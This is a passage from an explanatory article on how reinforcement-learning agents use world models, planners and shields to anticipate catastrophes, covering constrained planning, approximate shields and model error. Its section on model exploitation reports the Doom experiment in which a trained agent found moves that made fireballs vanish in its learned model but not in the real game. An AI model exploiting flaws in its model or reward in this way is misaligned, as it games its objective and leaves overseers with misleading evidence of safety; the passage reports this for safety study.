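# Predicting catastrophe with world models and simulators: planning ahead, model errors and transfer to reality

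## What it means to foresee a disaster with a model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a machine called an agent learns how to behave by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. It shifts towards the actions that scored well. A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given situation, so an agent that has one can examine the predicted outcome without acting. Engineers mostly build world models to save time and data, but agents can also use them to learn about disasters without experiencing them.

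*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent learning by trial and error, without a model or other prior knowledge, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. It may also have to relearn this, because once it avoids disasters it stops collecting examples of them, and a neural network that trains on recent experience can then forget what they were like. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes such a learner as "doomed to periodically experience catastrophes, just to remember that they exist".

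Most learning theory assumes either that no action has permanent effects or that somebody resets the agent after each attempt. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the usual standard of success rests on the same assumption. It requires the average shortfall per step to go to zero, which permits any number of terrible mistakes so long as they become infrequent. Where one mistake ends everything, the relevant measure is the product of the chances of surviving each step. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 has an excellent average but a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps. Plaut and colleagues conclude that the problem is hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action might be fatal. The agent needs another source of information. They propose a mentor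 whom it can ask, and a model is another candidate.

### States, actions and the point of no return

The standard notation for these problems is the Markov decision process. If a car is driving towards a pedestrian, the state *s* is everything that affects what happens next, namely the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position. The action *a* is what the agent chooses to do, which here is to accelerate, brake or do neither. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. The transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The reward is a number that scores each step, such as the metres gained.

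The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γ^*k*, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value.

A catastrophic state is one whose harm is severe and cannot be undone. The harm need not be large in scale. Plaut and colleagues count a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle as catastrophic. Designers can often list catastrophic states in advance, but they usually cannot list the states from which catastrophe has become unavoidable. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) divides all states into safe, irrecoverable and unsafe. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a car that has not hit anything yet but is moving too fast and too close to a curb for any steering or braking to prevent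 a collision. The point of no return is the last moment at which some available action can still avoid the catastrophic state.

This boundary is harder to write down than the disaster itself because it depends on speed, brakes and road surface together, that is, on the transition function. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. The driver can still stop in time if a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, but at 20 metres braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though the car has not yet hit anyone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) therefore ask the engineer to specify only the unsafe states, and they use a model to work out which other states lead to them.

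The same example suggests that the agent needs to look ahead only as far as its stopping time, since nothing later matters for avoiding a collision. A horizon (the number of steps the agent looks ahead) covering two and a half seconds would be enough. Other disasters require a longer horizon. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if a correction just before it would prevent it. They contrast this with losing a point in the video game Pong, where the decisive error may have occurred hundreds of frames earlier.

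A long delay between the point of no return and the harm also interacts badly with discounting, which shrinks late disasters along with late rewards. Thomas and colleagues worked out the penalty that compensates for this in a world without randomness. Suppose that disaster always follows within *H* steps of the point of no return, and that the agent then pays a penalty *C* at every step for ever after. An optimal agent will prefer safe actions if

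*C* > (*r*_max − *r*_min) / γ^*H* − *r*_max,

where *r*_max and *r*_min are the largest and smallest rewards available in a step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when *H* is 10. When *H* is 500 it has to be about 151. A designer who does not know how long the delay can be does not know how large the penalty must be either.

### Hand-built models and learned models

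*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines a model as reversible access to the transition function. With a model, an agent can return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions, whereas in the real world it has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Using each prediction as the starting point for the next produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of states.

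The idea goes back to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this design gave a controller an additional module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Many authors still reserve the term "world model" for learned models of this kind, but in the wider sense it also covers models that people write by hand. The difference matters a good deal for foreseeing disasters.

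Hand-built models consist of equations and rules. Examples are the rules of chess and physics engines, which are programs that compute how bodies move and collide. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a physics engine is guaranteed to conserve energy and momentum, keep solid objects from passing through one another, and keep friction within its physical limits. But a hand-built model contains only what somebody put into it, so a warehouse simulator with no spilled oil will never predict a slip on oil. People are even harder to include. Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, since the simulator would have to capture how a person changes strategy in response to the machine, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

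Learned models are built from records of what happened. The simplest, which Moerland and colleagues describe, is a table of counts. The estimated probability that *s′* follows action *a* in state *s* is the number of times it did so divided by the number of times the agent took that action there. If a robot has taken a certain step 200 times and fallen 3 times, the estimate is 1.5 per cent. If it has never fallen, the estimate is zero, whatever the true probability. Neural networks replace the table when there are too many states to count. They generalize to similar states, but little constrains their predictions on inputs unlike their training data (out-of-distribution inputs).

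A learned model's omissions also depend on what it predicts. Many models compress each observation into a latent state, a short internal description that discards some information, and predict how that state changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the variable that determines whether an action is safe. The risk of discarding that variable is greater in models such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, which predicts only the quantities its search procedure needs and never reconstructs the scene.

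Video generators reconstruct the scene in a form anyone can watch, but they imitate the statistics of footage and contain no explicit physical laws. As a result, *ContactGaussian-WM* (2026) notes, objects may change shape or vanish. Images also don't show everything that affects the outcome. *PhysCoRe* (2026) points out that with soft objects, the same images and actions can lead to very different results depending on the material. A convincing generated video of a robot lifting a bag is therefore poor evidence that the bag will hold.

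More recent world models predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. A language world model takes a text record of the agent's past actions and their results, and generates the result of the next action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven domains, including the command-line terminal and the Android phone. For Android, it generates the next screen as a web page. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next screen of desktop programs. It was developed because an agent in ordinary use can't try several actions from the same point and keep the best, even though software is digital and deterministic.

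These models leave out whatever the computer does not display. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The command may print nothing, even when it deletes the wrong file, but a later attempt to open that file must fail, so the model has to infer the change when it happens and keep track of it. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about agents that call outside tools and databases, where each call changes a state that the agent cannot observe.

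These differences don't make either physics simulators or learned simulators safer in every case. According to Wang and colleagues, the two differ in which assumptions someone has to check. A physics simulator may come with explicit conditions under which it is valid. For a learned simulator, someone has to check whether its training data covered the situation and whether it generalises from that data.

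### Three uses of a model

Wang and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which a model can affect what an agent does. The most direct is planning, in which a procedure called the planner compares the rollouts of candidate action sequences at the moment of action and picks one. The agent relies on the model for as long as it operates, and one error can affect many later steps. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. The robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, which is a correct choice given the prediction, and a small delay in execution leaves too little time to stop.

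An agent can also learn a policy from experience simulated by the model. The policy may then run without the model, which saves computation when a decision has to be quick. But the policy can retain errors it learned from the model, and nobody can then find them by inspecting the agent's predictions, because it no longer makes any.

Finally, developers can test a policy before release by using the model as a simulator, which returns a next state for each action the agent takes. Passing the test is stronger evidence of safety when the simulated conditions cover those the policy will face and when the simulator is more independent of the policy. If both learned from the same records, they may well have the same blind spot, and the policy will pass the test because of it.

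### Uncertainty, misses and false alarms

A forecast of disaster is seldom certain, for two reasons. The first is randomness in the world. A pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out, and no amount of study will settle which. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data or knowledge. An agent may not know how well its car brakes on wet leaves, for example, but a few measurements would reveal it. Both can appear in a forecast as the same number, such as a 5 per cent chance of collision, but they call for different responses. An agent can keep a margin against either, and it can also reduce its own ignorance by looking again, waiting or asking. Learning systems ordinarily reduce epistemic uncertainty by trying an action and observing the result, but an agent cannot safely do this when the outcome might be catastrophic.

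*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which the model does not represent the dangerous future at all. In its example, a car is turning left across traffic. The crossing will most likely be clear, but the decision to accelerate should depend on a less likely future in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. If the model has left the obstruction out of its description of the scene, better calibration (bringing the stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies) will not restore that future.

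An agent must eventually decide whether to act on a predicted probability of disaster. It can miss a disaster, or it can raise a false alarm and take an unnecessary precaution. One of these errors usually does far more harm than the other. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, derives a rule for balancing them. If a precaution gives full protection, it is worth taking whenever the probability of danger exceeds the loss from the precaution divided by the loss from the disaster. An animal that uses 100 calories to flee from a noise, and would lose 10,000 to a lion, should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse infers that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. Louder and more lion-like noises lower the overall share, though most alarms can still be false in a system that is working correctly.

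Nesse's rule minimises the average loss, but an agent that fears ruin has reason to accept more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection against it. For a moderately skilled forecasting system, average losses are lowest when it warns on 8 per cent of the harmless days. To limit losses in an unusually bad month, the best rate is 23 per cent.

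A warning threshold can also be too low. Roulston and Smith (2004) show that the best threshold can lie above the simple ratio of costs, because people stop heeding a system that gives too many false alarms. A machine that obeys every alarm has a different problem. If the disaster is bad enough, the ratio is close to zero, the estimated risk of almost every action exceeds it, and the agent does nothing. Saunders and colleagues met this problem when they trained a classifier to block catastrophic actions. They start with a threshold so low that it blocks many harmless actions, then raise it until the agent can learn its task. The resulting threshold partly reflects how cautious the agent can be while still learning, and it is only as good as the classifier's ability to tell catastrophic actions from harmless ones.

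Any threshold is useful only if the forecast is roughly right about disasters, and forecasts from models fail in three main ways. A planner that searches many action sequences for the best predicted result tends to choose ones whose results the model overestimates, which is known as model exploitation. Disasters are rare in the records models learn from, and often missing. And a policy that was safe in a simulator can fail in the real world because the simulator behaves differently from the real system, a difference known as the reality gap.

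## How a planner checks action sequences for disaster

Most agents that plan with a model use some form of model-predictive control, a method that engineers first developed for industrial plants. Take a cart that drives along a loading platform towards an open edge. It earns reward for every metre it covers, and going over the edge is the catastrophic state. Ten times a second, the planner repeats four steps:

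1. It proposes many action sequences, each of which lists what the cart might do (accelerate, hold its speed or brake) in every tenth of a second up to the horizon.
2. It rolls out each sequence in the model, starting from the cart's present position and speed.
3. It scores each rollout for reward and for harm, and picks the best sequence.
4. The cart carries out the first action only. The planner then discards the rest of the sequence, measures the new position and speed, and starts again.

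Moerland and colleagues define planning partly by the fact that plans are discarded after use. A plan covers only states near the current one, whereas a learned policy covers every state. Replanning also limits how long a prediction error can last. If a cart's brakes grip less well than the model predicted, the next measurement shows the cart further along than expected, and the planner starts its next plan from that position. Replanning only helps if a safe action is still available by then.

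With three choices in each tenth of a second, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences for the next two seconds, so planners test only a sample. The cross-entropy method starts with a broad normal distribution over the action at each step, draws several hundred sequences from it and simulates each one. It keeps the best few, called elites, and uses their mean and spread to set a narrower distribution for the next batch. After a few rounds, the samples cluster around one good plan.

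A constrained version of the method also considers harm when it chooses the elites. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses it with a learned world model. The planner counts a sequence as safe if its predicted harm, which is scored separately from reward, stays below a limit. When a round contains enough safe sequences, the elites are the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, they are the sequences with the lowest predicted harm, whatever their reward. So if no safe plan exists, the planner still returns the least harmful one it has found. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions in each of 6 rounds, so choosing a single action takes 45,000 one-step predictions.

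Averaging the elites is also risky. Suppose the cart can steer, and half the elites pass an obstacle on the left while the other half pass it on the right. Their mean runs into the obstacle. The next round of rollouts will usually reveal the collision, but SafeDreamer takes its final action from a new sample of the last distribution, which the planner never rolls out.

### Penalties, cost limits and limits on probability

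The simplest way to make a planner account for harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 5 extra points and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrecking the cart. If the penalty for a wreck is 1,000 points, the expected loss is 1 point and the planner takes the shortcut. It rejects the shortcut only if the penalty is above 5,000. In general, a planner with penalty *C* accepts a chance *p* of ruin whenever the gain exceeds *p* × *C*, so any finite penalty permits some chance of ruin if the reward is large enough. A huge penalty keeps the cart from moving, as does a warning threshold that is too low.

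The constrained Markov decision process keeps harm and reward apart. The designer defines a cost *c*, for example 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle, and the agent maximises reward subject to

E[Σ γ^*t* *c*_*t*] ≤ *b*,

where E is the average over possible outcomes and *b* is the limit. No amount of reward can now buy a cost above *b*. But costs below *b* are free, and the average hides how they are distributed. A limit of 2 admits an agent that brushes an obstacle for two steps in every run. It equally admits one that drives perfectly 99 times in 100 and spends 200 steps in a wreck on the hundredth. If the disaster ends the run and costs 1, then without discounting the expected cost is simply the probability of disaster, and a limit of 0.01 permits ruin in one run in a hundred.

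Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, in effect a self-adjusting penalty that rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm drops below it. In the version of SafeDreamer that adds a multiplier to its planner, the adjustment depends on the harm measured in real episodes, so some harm has to occur before the agent learns how heavily to weigh it.

A limit on the probability of disaster, *P*(disaster) ≤ δ, is closest to what a designer usually wants. But if an agent replans, the limit applies anew to each decision, so the total risk can exceed δ. To keep the total risk over 1,000 decisions below 1 per cent, each executed action can carry a risk of only about 0.001 per cent. Sampling can hardly verify a risk that small. If a planner rolls out one sequence 500 times in a stochastic model and sees no disaster, the probability of disaster in the model could still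 be as high as 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Confirming 0.001 per cent would take about 300,000 rollouts of that sequence without a disaster.

Limits on expected cost have the same problem, because they reset with each new plan. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) gives an example with plans of three steps and a cost limit of 1 per plan. An episode of 200 steps could then contain about 70 violations even though every plan respected the limit.

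Setting the limit to zero solves all this when the model is exact and deterministic, but learned models seldom predict exactly zero. Huang and colleagues found that theirs could assign a small positive cost even to completely safe states, so every plan might fail the test under a zero limit. For tasks with camera input, they used a limit of 2 per episode. The planner scales the predicted cost of its short plan up to a whole episode, so if an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan may have a predicted cost of up to 0.03. This is equivalent to a 3 per cent chance of one unit of harm, and the planner may accept that risk again at the next step.

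### How far ahead the planner has to look

All of these scores count only harm that occurs within the horizon. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres and two seconds to stop. A half-second rollout at constant speed covers 5 metres, so it first reaches the edge when the cart is 5 metres away. Even if the cart brakes fully from there, it goes over at about 7 metres per second. The rollout must last at least one second to cover the 10 metres the cart needs to stop.

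A one-second horizon is enough only if the planner brakes as soon as a constant-speed rollout reaches the edge. A planner that searches for the most rewarding sequence without a predicted fall needs a longer horizon. At 9 metres from the edge, the cart can no longer stop in time, but a plan to brake hard covers only 7.5 metres in the next second. The rollout ends with the cart still on the platform, so the planner counts the plan as safe. The planner keeps finding such plans until the cart is 7.5 metres from the edge. Even if the cart brakes hard from there, it goes over at 5 metres per second.

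| Horizon | Constant-speed rollout first reaches the edge at | If the cart brakes there | Search finds no safe-looking plan below | If the cart brakes there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | goes over at 7.1 m/s | 4.4 m | goes over at 7.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 10 m | stops at the edge | 7.5 m | goes over at 5 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | stops 5 m short | 9.4 m | goes over at 2.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 m | stops 10 m short | 10 m | stops at the edge |

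A searching planner therefore needs a horizon as long as the cart's full stopping time plus one decision interval, because the cart keeps moving until the planner next replans. More generally, the horizon must cover the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the harm, assuming the agent does its best to escape.

Longer horizons need more computation, and a learned model's errors grow along the rollout. To compensate for a short horizon, the planner can accept only plans that end with the cart stopped, but a half-second horizon would then limit the cart to 2.5 metres per second. Alternatively, the planner can add a learned estimate of the harm beyond the horizon.

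Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of a short horizon by giving one planner the benchmark's own simulator as its model, so its predictions were exact. With a horizon of 15 steps and no estimate of later harm, it still struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles. Latyshev and colleagues had similar trouble with a learned model and three-step plans. When they counted only the harm predicted within those steps, the planner could detect violations too late. Very tight limits restored safety but reduced reward considerably.

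### When a penalty is large enough

Thomas and colleagues derived their condition on the penalty *C* by comparing the total rewards of two agents. An agent that has passed the point of no return collects at most *r*_max per step for the *H* steps until disaster, then loses *C* at every step forever. An agent that stays safe collects at least *r*_min per step forever. The condition makes *C* large enough that the first agent's highest possible total is less than the second's lowest. The cart makes ten decisions a second and takes two seconds to stop, so *H* is 20. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of about 0.23 per step is enough.

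The condition assumes a world without randomness and a known limit on the delay *H*. For an agent with a learned model, Thomas and colleagues also assume that the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in its set. If at least one action is then worth *r*_min / (1 − γ), the value of collecting the minimum reward forever, the agent's preferred action is safe. In unfamiliar states the sets have to be large, so the worst cases are bad and there may be no action with that value. The theorem then doesn't establish whether the preferred action is safe.

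The tested algorithm departs from the theorem. It trains a policy on 10-step model rollouts, since planning at every step can be too slow for a robot. It also uses the average prediction of an ensemble instead of the worst one. Using the worst prediction gave poorer performance, probably because it made the agent too cautious to explore. The proof therefore does not cover the tested algorithm, which has to be judged by its experimental results.

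Those results come from four simulated robots that learned to run forward. A violation meant a fall or, for one robot, its head touching the ground. Compared with several methods that learn without a model, the algorithm earned similar or better rewards with a fraction of the violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning. The robots still fell during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but would not be at the edge of a platform.

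Randomness is a more serious obstacle. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which a safe action may carry a risk of ruin below *p*, while a dangerous one leads to ruin within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. One of its conditions can be met only if *q*γ^*H* is greater than *p*, so there must be a clear gap between safe and dangerous actions, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes late. At γ = 0.99, a 1.1 per cent risk of ruin in 20 steps counts for no more than a 0.9 per cent risk of ruin now, so raising the penalty would not make the agent choose the smaller risk. But the appendix also states that *q* cannot exceed *p*. If that is right, no penalty satisfies the condition when rewards are positive, and the extension needs repair before anyone could rely on it.

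### SafeDreamer and what followed

SafeDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose agent that learns a world model from experience and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. SafeDreamer's model compresses camera images into a latent state and uses it to predict future rewards and costs. Of the three variants, one plans at every step with the constrained cross-entropy method, another adds a Lagrange multiplier to this planner, and the last trains a cautious policy inside the model and does not plan while acting.

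Huang and colleagues tested the variants mainly on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots travel to targets or push boxes among obstacles. The variant that doesn't plan while acting earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a learned world model, and its penalties for unsafe behaviour were 94.3 per cent lower. The planning variant earned more reward when obstacles moved, perhaps because it could predict their motion while acting. But it had difficulty finding a trick for pushing a box quickly that the trained policy found.

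SafeDreamer sometimes reduced cost with little loss of reward. In a car-racing game where every step with a skidding wheel cost 1, DreamerV3 had an average cost of 580 and SafeDreamer 0.04, while SafeDreamer's reward was only 1.5 per cent lower. On a Formula One track, the cost fell from 56 to 0.43 and the reward fell by about a fifth. In a driving simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests on the road it had trained on, with an average cost of 2.2, where each unit is a step in which the car collided or left the road. A cost that is low by the benchmark's standards can therefore still include crashes.

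Latyshev and colleagues later found that a strict fixed cost limit can stop an agent from learning at all. Early in training its policy is unsafe, so predicted costs are high and almost no plan passes. Loosening the limit made violations rise steeply. Their system, SPOWL, instead accepts a plan only if the model predicts at least as much reward and no more cost than its own trained policy would produce. Otherwise it follows the policy. In the basic navigation task, an agent with no safety measures earned a reward of 27.5 at a cost of 52.3. SPOWL earned 26.9 at a cost of 1.5, and SafeDreamer earned 12.0 at a cost of 10.3.

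Latyshev and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, using distance sensors where SafeDreamer's main results used cameras, so it does not settle which design is better. It does show that a lack of violations can be misleading. On a task with a four-legged robot, SafeDreamer had no violations but earned almost no reward, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and these could end sooner. SPOWL's standard of safety is only as good as its current policy, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that it can still cause violations early in training.

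A planner can also miss a danger because its sensors do not show it. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the world model learn from the simulator's true state during training, while the finished agent sees only camera images. The agent reached nearly zero safety cost and took 28 per cent longer to train than SafeDreamer. The paper also offers a proof that agents without the extra information underestimate future risk, but the proof is doubtful because it uses the same equation for costs as for rewards, as though the agent chose its actions to maximise cost. For an agent that minimises cost, the inequality is reversed.

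Robots that follow written instructions are a harder test. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains such a robot's policy inside an interactive world model. In simulated tasks with obstacles near the target, it reports that 53 per cent of attempts succeeded safely, against 45 per cent for the best earlier safety method. When the obstacles were moved to places it had not trained on, both methods succeeded safely in just under 50 per cent of attempts.

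### Shields: working out the permitted actions in advance

A planner checks a limited number of action sequences, each covering a limited period. Shielding avoids both limits by using a much simpler model. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). An engineer writes an abstract model by hand, keeping only what matters for safety. An algorithm then computes which actions are permitted in every state, and the agent may choose any of them.

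The computation starts with all states that are not disasters. It removes every state where no action is guaranteed to keep the system within the remaining states, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. An action is permitted if every outcome the abstract model allows stays within the final set. This repeated removal accounts for disasters any number of steps ahead, so the computation doesn't need a planning horizon.

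For the cart, an abstract model might use three speeds and one decision per second, where each decision changes the speed by at most 5 metres per second. The shield is then a short table listing the distance to the edge that each action requires.

| Current speed | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | not possible |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 17.5 m |
| standing still | any distance | any distance | 5 m |

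When the cart is 15 metres from the edge and moving at 10 metres per second, the shield permits only braking, because holding speed for another second would leave the cart 5 metres from the edge, and it needs 10 metres to stop. The agent can learn by any method, including trial and error, since the actions the shield permits never lead over the edge.

This holds only if the abstract model includes everything the real cart might do. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the cart at only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The stopping distance is then 12.5 metres, and a cart that starts to brake at 10 metres, as the table allows, goes over the edge at about 4.5 metres per second. The engineer can assume the weaker brakes throughout, but this makes the cart slower on dry days. The number of states is the other difficulty, since a robot described by six quantities with 100 possible values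 each has a trillion states.

Researchers therefore also build approximate shields from learned world models, giving up the guarantee. *RECREG* (2026) tests one that relies on a recovery policy. In the benchmark's basic navigation task, this shield cut the violation rate from 5.6 per cent for unrestricted DreamerV3 to 0.5 per cent, but the return fell by 22 per cent. An earlier approximate shield had a violation rate of 0.4 per cent and a slightly lower return. A Lagrangian method kept more of the return but had about twice as many violations.

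The agent loses some of that return because it avoids dangerous routes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that restricting an agent's actions in this way need not reduce its return any further. If the restriction is permissive enough, the agent eventually performs as well as one trained directly under hard safety constraints. This guarantee does not cover an overcautious shield, such as one designed as if the floor were always wet.

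### Guaranteed Safe AI and the objection from model error

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of assurance for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof may show that harm is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability. The cart's shield is a small example of the three parts: the world model is the rule for speeds and distances, the specification is to stay on the platform, and the proof is the step-by-step removal of states.

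A proof has the advantage of covering every situation the model describes, including ones no tester would have thought of, whereas rollouts and test runs cover only the situations sampled.

A proof that a plan is safe can be wrong about the real world if the model is wrong. For example, a flawless proof about a cart that brakes well doesn't help if the floor is wet and the cart skids. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most involve things such as human bodies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail to support strong guarantees. The specification can also be a problem, because "do not harm anyone" is harder to write down precisely than "do not go over the edge."

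Proponents accept that the guarantee depends on the model, but reply that the model does not have to be exact. It can cover a range of possibilities, such as any braking strength from 3 to 6 metres per second squared, and the proof must then hold for all of them. The assumptions are also written down, so outsiders can examine and dispute them, whereas the assumptions behind a set of tests often remain unstated. The system can also compare the model's predictions with events while it operates, and switch to a simple backup mode when the two diverge.

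This reply works well for the cart, because a braking test at low speed, far from the edge, would reveal a wet floor in time. It is less convincing where the first visible sign of a wrong model comes after the point of no return, as it might with a new pathogen. If the model is widened to cover such cases, it may allow for so many possibilities that no useful action can be proven safe. Using the proposal beyond well-understood machinery therefore depends on building models that are broad enough to include the real dangers but narrow enough to permit useful work. For most settings where people would want such a guarantee, nobody has yet built such a model.

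## Why planners choose actions their model is wrong about

Suppose a planner has 1,000 candidate plans, 100 of which are fatal. For each fatal plan, its model independently has a 99 per cent chance of predicting the death. The planner rejects every plan for which the model predicts a death, which on average leaves 900 harmless plans and one fatal one. If it then chose at random from these, it would choose a fatal plan about 0.1 per cent of the time.

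But planners take the plan with the highest predicted reward. If the fatal plans all look more rewarding than the harmless ones, the planner will choose a fatal plan whenever the model has missed at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Searching for the highest reward makes the risk more than 500 times larger, even though the model and its error rate are the same in both cases.

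Fatal plans often look rewarding. The cart on the loading platform earns reward for every metre it travels, so plans that race towards the edge score higher than plans that brake. If the model fails to predict the fall, the score rises further, because the rollout continues past the edge and the planner counts metres that the real cart would never cover.

A wider search increases the risk that the model mistakes at least one fatal plan for a safe one. If it has a 1 per cent chance of missing each fatal plan, independently of the others, the risk is about 10 per cent with 10 fatal plans among the candidates and over 99.9 per cent with 1,000. To keep the risk below 1 per cent with 100 fatal plans, the model could miss only about one in 10,000.

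These figures assume independent errors. If all the errors come from a single flaw, so that the model misses either all 100 fatal plans or none, the planner's risk is 1 per cent, which is still ten times the risk of a random choice. Learned models probably fall between these two cases, since similar plans tend to share errors.

Even when no plan is fatal, choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward also tends to select one whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimates of their rewards contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors average about zero across all the plans, but the model will typically overestimate the best-looking plan by about 32 points.

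### The agent that put out fireballs

The best-known case of model exploitation is in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned copy of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

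Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Because this second network returned a new state for every action, it could replace the game. A controller with only 1,088 adjustable parameters learned to play inside the second network by simulated evolution, in which the variants that survived longest shaped the next generation.

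In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The learned game only approximated the real one and didn't even keep the number of monsters right. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state, which makes it much easier to find moves that manipulate the game.

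To make such tricks harder to find, they adjusted the sampling temperature, which controls how random the learned game is. At a low temperature, the network nearly always produces the most likely next state. Raising the temperature makes unlikely states more common, so fireballs follow less predictable paths and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game. The figure after each ± is the spread between runs.

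| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures got near-perfect scores in the learned game, but in the real game they did slightly worse than a player that acts at random, which survives for 210 steps.

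*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the experiment as a case of an agent exploiting a flaw in its world model. That explains the vanishing fireballs but not the worst scores in the table, which came at a temperature of 0.1. Ha and Schmidhuber report that at this temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the network could not switch from predicting no fireball to predicting one. The agent had no need to exploit the model, and it never learned to dodge. A higher temperature helps with both problems because it brings the fireballs back and makes tricks that depend on an exact response unreliable.

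Scores in the learned game didn't show which temperature was best. The agent with the highest score there had the lowest score in the real game, and only tests in the real game showed that a temperature of 1.15 worked better than the other settings. Failing those tests was harmless in Doom, but an agent that has to avoid real disasters can't choose its settings by risking a disaster with each one.

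Another design choice, which would matter more outside a game, was to end the learned game only when the predicted probability of death in a single step exceeded 50 per cent. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than sampling deaths at the predicted probability, because death is unlikely at any one step. But the rule treats every smaller risk as zero. An agent that runs a 10 per cent risk of death at each of 20 successive steps has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving them all, but in the learned game it would always survive.

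### How small errors grow along a rollout

A rollout can reach states unlike the training data even if the planner doesn't steer toward them. A small error in one prediction makes the next input slightly different from the training data, which leads to a larger error.

Talvitie demonstrated this in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* (2014) with a miniature golf game on a grid of 20 by 3 black and white pixels. The player hits a ball, which knocks down a wall, bounces back and then rolls towards a pit with a sliding cover. The player earns a point if the cover is in place when the ball arrives. The model predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood around it. A neighbourhood 9 pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but Talvitie used one only 7 pixels wide. The model then can't predict a pixel next to the ball with certainty, because the neighbourhood is too narrow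 to show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall.

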